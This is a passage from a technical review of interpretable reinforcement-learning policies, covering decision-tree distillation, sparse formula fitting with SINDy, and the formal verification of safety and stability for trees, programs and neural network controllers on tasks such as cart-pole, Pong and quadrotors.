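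On a continuous version of LunarLander, the network scored 262 and the full tree 236. The score fell to 164 when the tree was cut to 126 leaves, but was 206 with 32 leaves. The order of these trees is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 91 to 164. The 32-leaf tree did far better than SYMPOL's trees of similar size did on the standard version of the task. The two versions have different action spaces, but the gap suggests that some of SYMPOL's loss comes from its training method rather than the size of its trees.

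Pruning by visit count can make a controller unsafe. A branch that handles an emergency may run only once in 100,000 episodes, so it is among the first candidates for removal. Ringer and Tokic recognised that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for reward, and the reward check protects those. But the check uses an average over test runs, and losing an emergency branch would hardly change that average. Engineers should therefore prove safety for the final pruned tree.

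In the most extreme case of simplification, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trained a soft tree to schedule bridge maintenance and pruned it to a single test with two outcomes. The test uses the shares of a bridge element in good and in fair condition to choose between maintenance and repair. The pruned tree performed about as well as a neural network. An agency can also add rules to such a tree, such as one requiring rehabilitation whenever more than 10 per cent of an element is in the worst condition.

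### When the tree is too large to read

Trees get large partly because most of them test one variable at a time. The braking rule for the wall compares the gap with v²/10 + 0.5v, which rises from 0 at a standstill to 105 metres at 30 m/s. A tree that can only test the gap or the speed must approximate this curve with steps, each set to the curve's highest value in its speed range to stay safe. To also avoid braking more than 1 metre too early, the tree needs about 105 speed ranges with two leaves each, or about 210 leaves in total.

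Robots have many more variables. Bastani and colleagues distilled a neural network controller into a decision tree for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables and six motors. The tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of 4 per cent, but it had 9,757 nodes, 4,879 of them leaves. A person could still follow one decision, but reading every leaf, at ten seconds each, would take more than 13 hours. The tree is better suited to checking by software, which was the team's aim.

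Ringer and Tokic's distilled half-cheetah tree had at most 1,024 leaves and scored 5,023, 44 per cent less than its teacher network's 8,898. It still scored higher than VIPER's tree and had about a fifth as many leaves, though the scores are only roughly comparable because the two teams may have used different versions of the simulator. A small percentage loss can simply mean that the teacher network was weak. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917.

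### Fitting a short formula

A formula can express smooth relationships that a tree can only approximate. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced a method called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) for finding such formulas. It assumes that the equations of most physical systems contain only a few terms. The engineer writes down a list of candidate terms, such as powers, products and sines of the variables, and the method selects the few that matter. In matrix form, the model is

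Y = Θ(X)Ξ.

Each row of X is a recorded state and the action, if there is one. Θ(X) contains the value of every candidate term for every row. Y contains the quantities to predict, such as the next state, and Ξ contains the coefficients, most of which should be zero. The original paper mainly predicts rates of change, but predicting the next state avoids estimating those rates from noisy measurements.

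An ordinary least-squares fit gives almost every candidate a non-zero coefficient. Trying every possible combination of terms soon becomes impractical, because 20 candidates already allow about a million. SINDy instead repeats a simple procedure:

1. Fit all the coefficients by least squares.
2. Set every coefficient smaller in size than a threshold λ to zero.
3. Fit the remaining terms again, and repeat until no more drop out.

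Take the car from the wall example, with u = 1 for braking and u = 0 for holding the speed, and assume that it doesn't stop within the half second. Given noisy data and six candidate terms, a first fit of the next speed might be

v′ = 0.04 + 0.001d + 0.98v − 2.41u + 0.0006v² − 0.003uv.

With λ = 0.1, only the terms in v and u remain, and the second fit might give the correct equation, v′ = 1.00v − 2.50u.

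The choice of λ can affect safety. Suppose the brakes weaken at high speed, so that the true equation also contains +0.02uv. At 30 m/s, this term means braking removes only 1.9 m/s instead of 2.5, but a threshold of 0.1 would delete it because its coefficient is too small. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing models on data held back from the fit and looking for the point where extra terms stop improving accuracy much. *Dynamics-aware identification of governing equations from sparse and noisy data* (2026) gives similar advice for experimental data and suggests keeping terms that remain in repeated fits. LASSO, a common alternative to thresholding, penalizes large coefficients during the fit. According to *AC-SINDy* (2026), thresholding has worked better in practice for finding models with few terms.

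*Ensemble-SINDy* (2021) fits many models instead of one, each to a different random sample of the data or with some candidate terms left out. Taking the median of each coefficient makes the result less sensitive to noise. The spread of the coefficients also provides an error estimate for each prediction:

Var[y(x)] = Θ(x) Cov(ξ) Θ(x)ᵀ,

where ξ is the list of coefficients for one predicted quantity and Cov(ξ) describes how they vary across the models. In the car's equation, suppose that the coefficient of v has a standard deviation of 0.01, the coefficient of u has one of 0.05, and the two vary independently. The standard deviation of the predicted speed after braking is then 0.05 m/s at a speed of 2 m/s, and 0.21 m/s at 20 m/s.

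These are estimates, not bounds on the error. If the list of candidates lacks a term needed to describe the system, every model in the ensemble will lack it too, and their predictions can agree but be wrong.

### Polynomials as controllers

The same regression can imitate a policy if Y contains a network's actions. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) did this after using fitted dynamics models to reduce the real experience needed for training. In one test, a cart must swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. A cubic polynomial with at most 55 coefficients closely matched a network with 4,674 parameters in runs from 15 slightly different starting states. The polynomial also gave smoother commands and did better where the network had overfitted to a particular run.

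A person can calculate one action from the polynomial's 55 terms but would struggle to see how the terms combine in every state. The polynomial's main advantage may be that software has strong methods for polynomial inequalities.

The approach worked less well for a cylinder in a flowing fluid. The controller observes the lift on the cylinder and how fast that lift is changing, and rotates the cylinder to reduce drag. The network cut drag by 8.7 per cent, while the polynomial that imitated it cut drag by only 3.7 per cent. The network had learned to switch abruptly between maximum rotation in one direction and maximum rotation in the other. A low-degree polynomial can't switch that abruptly, so it applied weak control in a wide band between the extremes.

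The training data may have contributed. Zolman and colleagues fitted the polynomial to states on and around the paths that the network follows. Under the polynomial's control, the system drifted into regions with few examples, where the ensemble's error estimates were large. DAgger addresses this problem by recording the states that the student reaches. Zolman and colleagues suggest that better sampling could help.

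### Does readability have to cost performance?

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that people wrongly assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, especially for data with meaningful variables. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved a version of this for control in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*. They showed that in a maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, a decision tree can always find a shortest path to the goal, and its depth grows only as log k + 2^d.

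In two dimensions, the proof extends the edges of every obstacle, and lines through the goal, across the whole maze. This creates a grid of rectangles, each completely blocked or completely free. The central step shows that some shortest path always runs through corners of this grid. The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, which takes a number of tests proportional to log k. It then compares the routes through the rectangle's corners (at most four) and sends the agent along the best one.

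The result limits the tree's depth but not its total size. With 100 obstacles there can be 201 lines in each direction, which produce about 40,000 rectangles. Choosing an action takes only about 19 tests, but the tree has tens of thousands of leaves. For someone reviewing a policy for safety by reading it, such a tree is no more readable than the half-cheetah controller. The proof also assumes a known map and moves that either work as intended or, with a fixed probability, leave the agent where it is.

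Rudin's broader claim fits many of the experiments. In 4 of the 17 tasks that Vos and Verwer tried, a tree of at most 16 leaves beat both neural networks. The cylinder is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it appears, because the network used a simple strategy of rotating fully one way on one side of a boundary and fully the other way on the other side. A formula for the boundary, plus a rule for picking the direction, might lose much less than 5 percentage points. If so, the polynomial did badly because it was the wrong kind of readable policy.

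The claim remains unproven for complex robots. Mansour and colleagues point out that good readable policies for games such as Go and chess may exist even if no one has found them. The same could be true of half-cheetah and Walker2d, but the trees described here either grew to thousands of nodes or lost a large share of the network's reward.

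## How is a safety constraint proved for a readable policy?

A small tree can have a very short safety proof. Suppose that a system has one state variable, a position p that must stay between 0 and 1, and that the policy makes a single test:

- if p < 0.6, move by +0.2;
- otherwise, move by −0.3.

The proof covers every position at once by splitting the interval at the threshold and working out where each piece moves. Positions from 0 up to 0.6 move to the range from 0.2 up to 0.8, and positions from 0.6 to 1 move to the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Both ranges lie between 0 and 1, so a run that starts in the interval is still there one step later. The same argument applies to every later step, so the interval is an invariant set and the policy keeps any run that starts there safe forever.

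The calculation also gives the range of safe thresholds. If τ replaces 0.6, the first piece ends at τ + 0.2 and the second begins at τ − 0.3, so any τ from 0.3 to 0.8 is safe. If τ were 0.9, positions between 0.8 and 0.9 would move past 1. A verifier would return those positions as a counterexample, and an engineer could see which number in the policy to change.

### Trees with many variables

An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box. The tree assigns the same action to every state in that box. A verifier can treat these boxes like the two pieces of the interval. It cuts a set of states at the tree's thresholds, applies each leaf's action to its piece, and checks which states each piece leads to.

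One such step completes the proof only if the set of safe states is itself invariant, which it was not in the wall example. Otherwise the verifier has to find a smaller invariant set or follow the pieces from the starting states one step at a time. In a tree with L leaves, each piece can split into up to L pieces at every step, so there can be Lᵏ pieces after k steps. Even with two leaves, 200 steps could produce 2²⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10⁶⁰.

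Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every decision tree whether a run will ever reach a given region, even when each step just adds the action to the state, as in the interval example. Their proof builds trees that run simple programs. Two variables hold whole numbers, a third holds the current line of the program, and the leaves carry out the instructions. An algorithm that could decide whether the run reaches the region could also decide whether any such program stops, which is impossible. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

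Proving that a readable policy is safe can therefore still take a long time. But a piece often lies within a single leaf and so does not split, and verifiers have succeeded with small trees on simple tasks.

### A game that the tree never loses

Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to check VIPER's tree for a simplified version of Pong. The game has one paddle at the bottom of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball bounces off the other three sides. The state is the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom without hitting the paddle.

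The team set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. They assumed that the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so a trip down and back up, which is at most 40 units, takes at most 40 steps. If the claim holds, it applies again each time the ball returns, so the player never loses. The argument for the interval has the same form, except that each round takes one step instead of up to 40.

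To write this as a formula, the team divided the states into regions S₁, S₂ and so on. Within each region the tree picks one action and the ball moves in one way, so the next state is a linear function of the current one. Z3 then looks for a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s₄₀ that meets three conditions:

- s₀ is in the upper half of the screen;
- whenever a state is in region Sᵢ, the next state is the one that the linear function for Sᵢ gives;
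- none of the states s₁ to s₄₀ is in the upper half.

If no such sequence exists, the tree never loses. If one exists, the values Z3 finds describe a specific run in which the ball does not return.

Z3 found such a run for the 31-node tree. The run led the team to the fault near the edge of the screen, where the tree chose a clearly poor action. They repaired it with an extra test. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also removed the fault without changing the tree. After either repair, Z3 proved that no counterexample remained. Each check took just under 5 seconds.

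Z3 needed only a manageable number of linear pieces. Readability helped with the repair because the team could find the faulty region and add a test for it by hand.

The team had no equations for the real Atari game, so they could not attempt the same proof for the larger tree that plays it. Instead, they measured the tree's robustness, which is how far all the inputs can shift before the chosen action changes. At five random states, this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Robustness can help when sensors are noisy, but it does not guarantee that the chosen action is correct.

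### Balancing a pole for ten steps

Cart-pole is a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Bastani and colleagues distilled a decision tree with one test and two leaves that got a perfect score while moving the cart to the right. The solver Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays close to upright from any starting state where all four variables are within 0.05 of zero.

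The team made this proof possible by replacing the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright, and by checking only the first ten steps. At the usual 0.02 seconds per step, the proof covers a fifth of a second. They did not find an invariant set for this task, so the result cannot be extended to later steps as it was in Pong.

### Proving that the pole settles

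The team also tried to prove that a cart-pole tree is stable. The first attempt failed because the tree was unstable, as was the network it came from. The reward depended only on the pole not falling, so both policies could earn a perfect score without ever settling.

The researchers then replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that computes actions from a model of the system and is itself stable near the target. The new tree again had one test, but each leaf held a linear rule instead of a fixed action.

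To prove stability, they looked for a Lyapunov function with a technique called sum-of-squares optimization. It relies on the fact that a polynomial written as a sum of squares can never be negative. Take a system with one variable, dx/dt = x³ + a, and the policy a = −x. Let V = x² be the energy. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x(x³ − x) = −2x²(1 − x²).

Pick a number ρ between 0 and 1 and rewrite the rate at which V falls:

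−dV/dt = 2x²(ρ − x²) + 2(1 − ρ)x².

Where x² ≤ ρ, the first term cannot be negative, and the second is positive unless x = 0. So V falls until x = 0. Since ρ can be as close to 1 as we like, every run that starts with |x| < 1 settles at the target. At x = 1 the policy exactly cancels the outward push, and beyond that point the system diverges.

With more variables, software does the rewriting. For cart-pole, the solver looked for a quadratic V and the largest ρ for which the proof works. The method needs polynomials, so the team replaced the sines and cosines in the equations of motion with degree-5 approximations. Finding ρ, the second stage of the search, took 3.9 seconds. The region it found contains every state with all four variables within 0.03 of the target. This is smaller than the region of starting states in the ten-step proof, but the stability result has no time limit. A method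 that checks the states cell by cell had covered only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the region's volume after more than ten minutes.

The proof has a gap because it covers only one leaf's linear rule, which applies only inside that leaf's box. A run can leave the box while V is still falling, and then another rule takes over. Preventing this requires the whole region V ≤ ρ to fit inside the box, but Bastani and colleagues use only the part of the region that overlaps the box.

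### What happens between decisions

The Z3 proofs check the state only when the policy makes a decision, so they could miss a collision like the one in the gentle-braking example. Schilling and colleagues developed the first algorithm that verifies decision trees in continuous time.

At each decision, the algorithm cuts the set of possible states at the tree's thresholds. It then follows each piece through the equations of motion until the next decision. It does this with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval wide enough to contain the approximation error. A Taylor model covers every moment between decisions, so the algorithm can detect even a brief violation. Most of the error comes from the cuts, because the algorithm replaces each curved set with a box before cutting it.

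One of the trees they verified balances the pole with two tests:

- if the pole's angle is at most −0.014, push left;
- otherwise, if its angular velocity is at most −0.201, push left;
- otherwise, push right.

Negative values mean that the pole leans or moves to the left. The team proved that the pole stays within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of upright. The analysis covered half a second of motion. By then, every combination of angle and angular velocity the system could reach was already in the sets the algorithm had computed, so the bound holds forever.

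The proof leaves out the cart's position because neither the tree's decisions nor the pole's motion depends on it. But if the track has limited length, the cart also has to stay on it, and the proof does not cover that constraint. Reading the three rules reveals the omission, because none of them would bring the cart back if it drifted away.

The largest tree in the experiments had 177 nodes and steered a simulated quadrotor along a corridor for 30 decisions. The paper gives the time taken to verify it as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. The team also proved that a nine-node tree always gets the car out of the valley in MountainCar within 132 steps. They could not verify a controller for the version of cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down. Vos and Verwer needed a much larger tree for that version.

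Part of the success came from using the tree's structure. The algorithm explores only the leaves that the current states can reach, and it doesn't cut a set when those leaves share the same action. On the same problems, a general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions couldn't get past the first cut.

They found that the difficulty of verifying a tree depends more on how often the set of possible states straddles a threshold than on the number of nodes, which is a poor guide. This can put trees at a disadvantage to neural networks. A tree may assign opposite actions to two nearly identical states on opposite sides of a threshold, whereas a neural network usually assigns similar actions to similar states, which makes the states easier to follow as a group.

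### High scores and long proofs

A proof that covers only ten time steps can miss faults that appear later. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) selected six cart-pole policies that scored at least 490 out of 500, three distilled with VIPER and three trained directly with SYMPOL. Their verifier follows boxes of states through each policy's decision tree and rounds every bound outwards so that rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof.

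All six policies passed the ten-step check, but none passed a 200-step check, and one was provably safe for only 27 steps. The reward covered both parts of the constraint, keeping the pole up and keeping the cart on the track, so a badly chosen reward does not explain the result. Only a few starting states lead to failure, so they had little effect on the average reward.

A failed proof can be a false alarm, so the team searched for real failures by simulation and found them for two of the six policies. For one of these, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to a failure. A tester who ran this policy 1,000 times would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of seeing one.

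Small trees did not do better. The team distilled 21 trees, with limits of between 2 and 128 leaves, and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. They found an actual run that failed for 20 of them, so for these trees, at least, the proofs failed mainly because the policies were unsafe, not because the verifier was too weak.

### Using a failed proof to retrain the tree

König and colleagues then used the counterexamples to improve the trees. For cart-pole, their method repeats these steps up to 11 times:

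1. Follow the boxes from the starting states until one of them crosses a safety limit.
2. Take the part of the box that crossed, and undo the last ten actions to find the region it came from.
3. Retrain the tree, starting half of the training runs in such regions and half in the usual starting states.
4. Verify the new tree, and keep it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before.

The second step is needed because it is too late to act once the pole has passed its limit. In the interval example with a threshold of 0.9, the verifier would first report positions above 1. Undoing one move gives the positions between 0.8 and 0.9, where a different action would still help.

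Over 48 runs on cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, or a little under two seconds. To measure how much the counterexamples contributed, the team also ran the loop with every training run starting in the usual states. This version reached at least 85.2 steps, so much of the improvement came from extra training and from using the verifier to choose which trees to keep. The counterexamples made the improvement faster, since two rounds with them achieved about as much as ten without.

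No cart-pole tree reached the goal of 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs because the policies switch actions often and each switch can split the boxes. The trees in those runs might be safe for longer, so the averages are lower bounds.

The average score on cart-pole also fell, from 496 to 423. The team suggests this is because retraining runs stopped after 200 steps, whereas the score counts up to 500. But the version without counterexamples had the same limit and fell only to 477, so training on the counterexamples probably lowered the score too.

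The results on MountainCar were much better. The requirement there was to reach the top of the hill within 200 steps, which is a goal rather than a danger to avoid. The verifier divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 strips and checked each one. The original policies provably reached the goal from 55.7 per cent of the strips on average. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs produced a policy with a proof for every strip, compared with 46 of 60 without counterexamples. The average score also rose from 84 to 92, so provability and performance did not conflict on this task.

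MountainCar has two state variables and cart-pole has four. The team also used a different kind of set for MountainCar, a zonotope, which can have slanted sides. Position and velocity are closely linked in this task, and a slanted set preserves that link, which a box would lose. Cutting a zonotope at a threshold introduces some error, but the error matters less when the policy switches actions less often.

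### Larger trees and weaker guarantees

Researchers can handle larger trees if they accept an estimated probability in place of a proof about every run. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, analysed trees with about 1,800 tests each. They had distilled the trees from neural networks that steer groups of five to seven drones over a grid. They estimated the chance of a collision at 0.3 per cent, below a limit of 1 per cent.

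This figure depends on a statistical model of how neighbouring drones move, which the team estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They calculate that for seven drones, errors in this model could raise the collision probability by up to 1.68 percentage points. That increase alone would exceed the 1 per cent limit, although the team describes the total as still well below it. The analysis is also meant to support claims about the original networks, but the team checked the link between the two only by simulation.

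Verifiers can also work with tree-based policies too complex for a person to read. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) extends safety proofs to policies that combine the outputs of many trees. The method groups states and reasons about the groups, which over-approximates the reachable set.

### Policies written as programs

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* gives a program that controls the acceleration of a simulated racing car. It uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. The acceleration is the sum of three terms:

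- 3.97 times the gap between the target and the current engine speed;
- 0.01 times the sum of the last five gaps;
- 48.79 times the drop in engine speed since the previous reading.

The team proved that the car accelerates smoothly. If the recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A reader can check this by hand. The third term changes by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29, and a switch between the two targets changes the first term by 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.16. Everything else adds less than 0.03, so the total is below 0.49.

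This proof covers only the program, with no model of the car or the track, so it can't show that the car stays on the road. The team also proved limits on the size of the actions, but acknowledged that these limits are not very useful because the simulator already restricts the actions. The program drove more slowly than the neural network, taking 62 seconds per lap on the easier track compared with 54.

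Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, proved safety for programs and their environments together. To keep a pendulum upright, they searched for a linear program that imitates a neural network and found

a = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. The program pushes against both the lean and the fall. Their proof uses a polynomial E with three properties:

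- E is zero or negative at every starting state;
- E is positive at every unsafe state;
- E never increases from one step to the next.

A run that starts with E at or below zero can therefore never reach an unsafe state. E is a barrier function with the signs reversed and a stricter rule about how it may change. The team found the coefficients of E with sum-of-squares optimization, which Bastani and colleagues also used for stability.

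A single linear rule is not always enough. If the solver finds no suitable E for all the starting states, the method picks one starting state and keeps halving the region around it until it finds a rule and a proof. It then picks a starting state the proof does not cover and repeats. Each round adds a branch to the program. For an oscillator with position x and velocity y, the first rule was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its proof left out a corner of the starting region, which the method covered with a second rule, 0.88x − 2.34y.

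Zhu and colleagues found programs with safety proofs for all 15 systems they tried, and the longest search took about 20 minutes. The systems had between 2 and 18 variables, though 16 of the 18 in the largest belong to a filter that smooths a signal. The proofs cover only discrete time steps, mostly 0.01 seconds apart in the experiments, so the system could still violate the constraint between steps.

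The finished programs are only partly readable. When the team required the pendulum to stay within 23 degrees of upright, the method produced a program with three branches. Each branch has a short linear rule, but the condition for using the first rule is a polynomial with 13 terms that begins 17533η⁴ + 13732η³ω. A person would struggle to tell from these polynomials where each rule applies, yet the safety proof depends on them.

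The programs also performed worse than the networks. On cart-pole, the system took an average of 1,913 steps to settle under the program, but 681 when the network stayed in control and the program acted only as a shield, overriding actions that would take the system out of the proved region. In 1,000 pendulum runs, the network alone broke the 23-degree limit 60 times. With the shield, it never did, and the program overrode the network only 65 times in 5 million decisions. The proof for the shielded system relies on the program and its polynomials, so nobody needs to read the network.

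## Can a neural network policy be verified without being readable?

A safety proof has to be correct, but nobody has to understand the policy it covers. If software can prove that a neural network never crashes the car, engineers can keep the network instead of distilling it into a tree, accepting a lower reward, and asking reviewers to read thousands of leaves. Reviewers are also unreliable, as the capture-the-flag study showed. On this view, readability is a convenience at best. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, even gave the unreadability of networks as a reason to build verifiers, because "manual reasoning about large DNNs [deep neural networks] is impossible".

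Verifiers can now prove closed-loop properties of neural network policies without anyone reading the network, for small systems with up to about ten state variables. They still need a usable description of the environment, and a readable policy has some advantages that a proof does not provide.

### Bounding what a network can output

Most verifiers work by computing limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. Many networks consist of neurons that compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two of them,

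N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

and inputs from 0 to 2.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are valid but loose, because the output could be −1 only if x were 0 in the first neuron and 2 in the second.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the calculation. The first neuron's output is exactly x, because x is never negative here. The second neuron's graph has a kink at x = 1, but it always lies between 0 and x/2, the straight line joining its two ends. So N(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2 and at most x, which means it lies between 0 and 2.

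The verifier can get the exact range by splitting the inputs at the kink, x = 1. From 0 to 1, the second neuron is off and N(x) = x. From 1 to 2, both neurons are on and N(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1. Splitting is not enough with plain intervals, which still give 0 to 2 for the right half.

A better choice of line can make the split unnecessary. As Li and colleagues explain, the line below a kinked ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1. With slope 1, the second neuron's output is at least x − 1, so N(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, tunes these slopes (the α in its name) automatically.

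The same bounds can prove something about a closed loop. Suppose that the water in a tank is x metres above its target level, with x between 0 and 2, and that the network controls a drain so that

x′ = x − 0.5N(x).

Since N(x) lies between x/2 and x, the next value x′ lies between 0.5x and 0.75x. The excess shrinks by at least a quarter at every step and never becomes negative, so every run settles at the target. The Lyapunov function here is x. The proof used the network's weights and the equation for the tank. Software can do the same arithmetic for a network with thousands of neurons, even if no one could follow how that network works.

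### From single decisions to closed loops

Splitting can take a great deal of computation. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 10⁹⁰.

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that a verifier can often avoid most of these cases. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and if none exists, the property holds. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. Earlier specialised tools could handle a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons, whereas Reluplex proved properties of aircraft networks with 300 neurons. The team also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so some networks will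 probably always take too long to verify.

The properties concerned single decisions. One was that a network reports no conflict whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. These properties did not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because that depends on how the aircraft move after each decision.

For closed-loop properties, engineers can combine the policy, the dynamics and the Lyapunov function into one calculation and give it to a verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The verifier first looks for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it works backwards from the result to the state, replacing each non-linear step with linear bounds. Where these bounds are too loose, it splits the range of states into smaller pieces and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once.

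The verifier accepts only box-shaped ranges of states, but the states below a given level of a Lyapunov function V usually form a curved region. Li and colleagues get around this with an "or". Let g(x) be the state that follows x in the closed loop. For every state x in a box, the verifier checks that either

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is still in the box.

The first option exempts states outside the curved region, such as those in the corners of the box, where V might not decrease. If the check succeeds, every run that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there, and V shrinks at each step by at least a fraction κ, which is a quarter in the tank example.

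The verifier checks a barrier function h in the same way. Every state in a box that contains the whole safe set must either lie outside that set or meet the condition on how fast h may fall. The verifier computes h's rate of change from the dynamics and the derivatives of h.

V and h can be neural networks too. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the general scheme. A proof rule sets the conditions a function must meet, training produces a candidate, and a verifier checks whether the candidate meets them. If it does, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the counterexamples can become training data for the next candidate. Engineers can also train the controller directly on the verifier's bounds. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, Li and colleagues report that verification was five times faster after this kind of training than after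 training on counterexamples.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks a ReLU-based Lyapunov function exactly, one linear region at a time, including for systems with neural network controllers. The paper also proves that the problem is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast for every network is very unlikely to exist.

### How large are the systems with proofs?

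In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran six tools on 12 standard tasks in which a neural network controls a moving system. In most tasks, the system has to reach a goal, avoid unsafe states, or both within a fixed number of steps. Their own tool, CLIPPER, computes linear bounds for the network and the dynamics together. The table compares CLIPPER with OVERTVerify, a 2022 solver, on five of the tasks.

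| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 111 s |
| Cart on a spring | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 984 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 16,348 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | not supported |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and no other tool proved either of the other two. None of the six tools could verify the 12-variable quadrotor. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for a 12-variable airplane in 14.6 seconds, but the airplane's specification was false. The largest systems with proofs had six variables. These results cover only a limited number of steps and do not check what happens between them.

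The largest certified system appears to be a quadrotor with ten state variables, in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026). The certified property is contraction, which means that any two runs move closer together under a suitable measure of distance. The guarantee has no time limit, but contraction alone does not ensure that the quadrotor avoids obstacles.

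Controllers can work on larger systems than verifiers can handle. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes a working controller for a 12-variable quadrotor, but the evidence for its stability comes from testing. For a six-variable quadrotor, the paper proves that the system never leaves a certain region once inside. On two-variable systems, its verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a solver that many earlier studies used.

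The certified networks also tend to be small. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025), the controllers have two to four layers of eight neurons each. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a stability task with a shallow controller for the six-variable quadrotor. Verifiers had to check only random parts of the region of interest, and the task's proposers sized these parts to fit the time limit.

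Engineers with a new verification problem may have to check easier properties than the one they want to prove. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) concerns a drone with six state variables whose network acts every half second. The drone can stay in the air indefinitely, so the team wanted a proof without a time limit. Existing tools could not provide one, so they checked two easier properties instead, one that left out the overall dynamics and one that covered a limited time.

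Ten variables is far fewer than a walking robot has, but trees have not clearly done better. VESPA's verifier usually ran out of memory on cart-pole, which has four variables. The linear programs that Zhu and colleagues proved safe are only a partial exception, because most of the variables in their largest system belong to a signal filter.

### Are readable policies faster to verify?

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues reported that measuring robustness was much faster for a decision tree than for a neural network. Measuring the robustness of VIPER's 769-node tree for Atari Pong took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five states. For a neural network, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's results were also more precise, to within 0.00001 compared with 0.1 for the network.

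This is weak evidence today. The network in the test was not the tree's teacher, which played from screen images. The team trained a separate network on the same seven variables as the tree, so the two policies may have behaved differently. Newer verifiers have long since surpassed Reluplex. The tree's size also mattered, since the 7,967-node tree from DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state, longer than the network took at its easiest state. Bastani and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no way to verify the stability of a neural network policy except checking states cell by cell, but other methods now exist.

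A more recent comparison, *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), covers whole runs. Its networks use logical formulas in place of ordinary neurons. The inputs are yes-or-no conditions, such as whether y ≤ 5. Each hidden neuron joins some of these with AND or OR, and each action's score is the sum of the weights of the neurons that are true. The policy picks the available action with the highest score.

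These networks were trained to imitate ordinary ones on 26 planning tasks, such as driving a truck along an icy road. The state variables are whole numbers, but some tasks have more than 10⁴⁴ states. The verifier groups similar states and searches for a route from a starting group to an unsafe one. If it finds a route that the real policy cannot take, it uses smaller groups and searches again.

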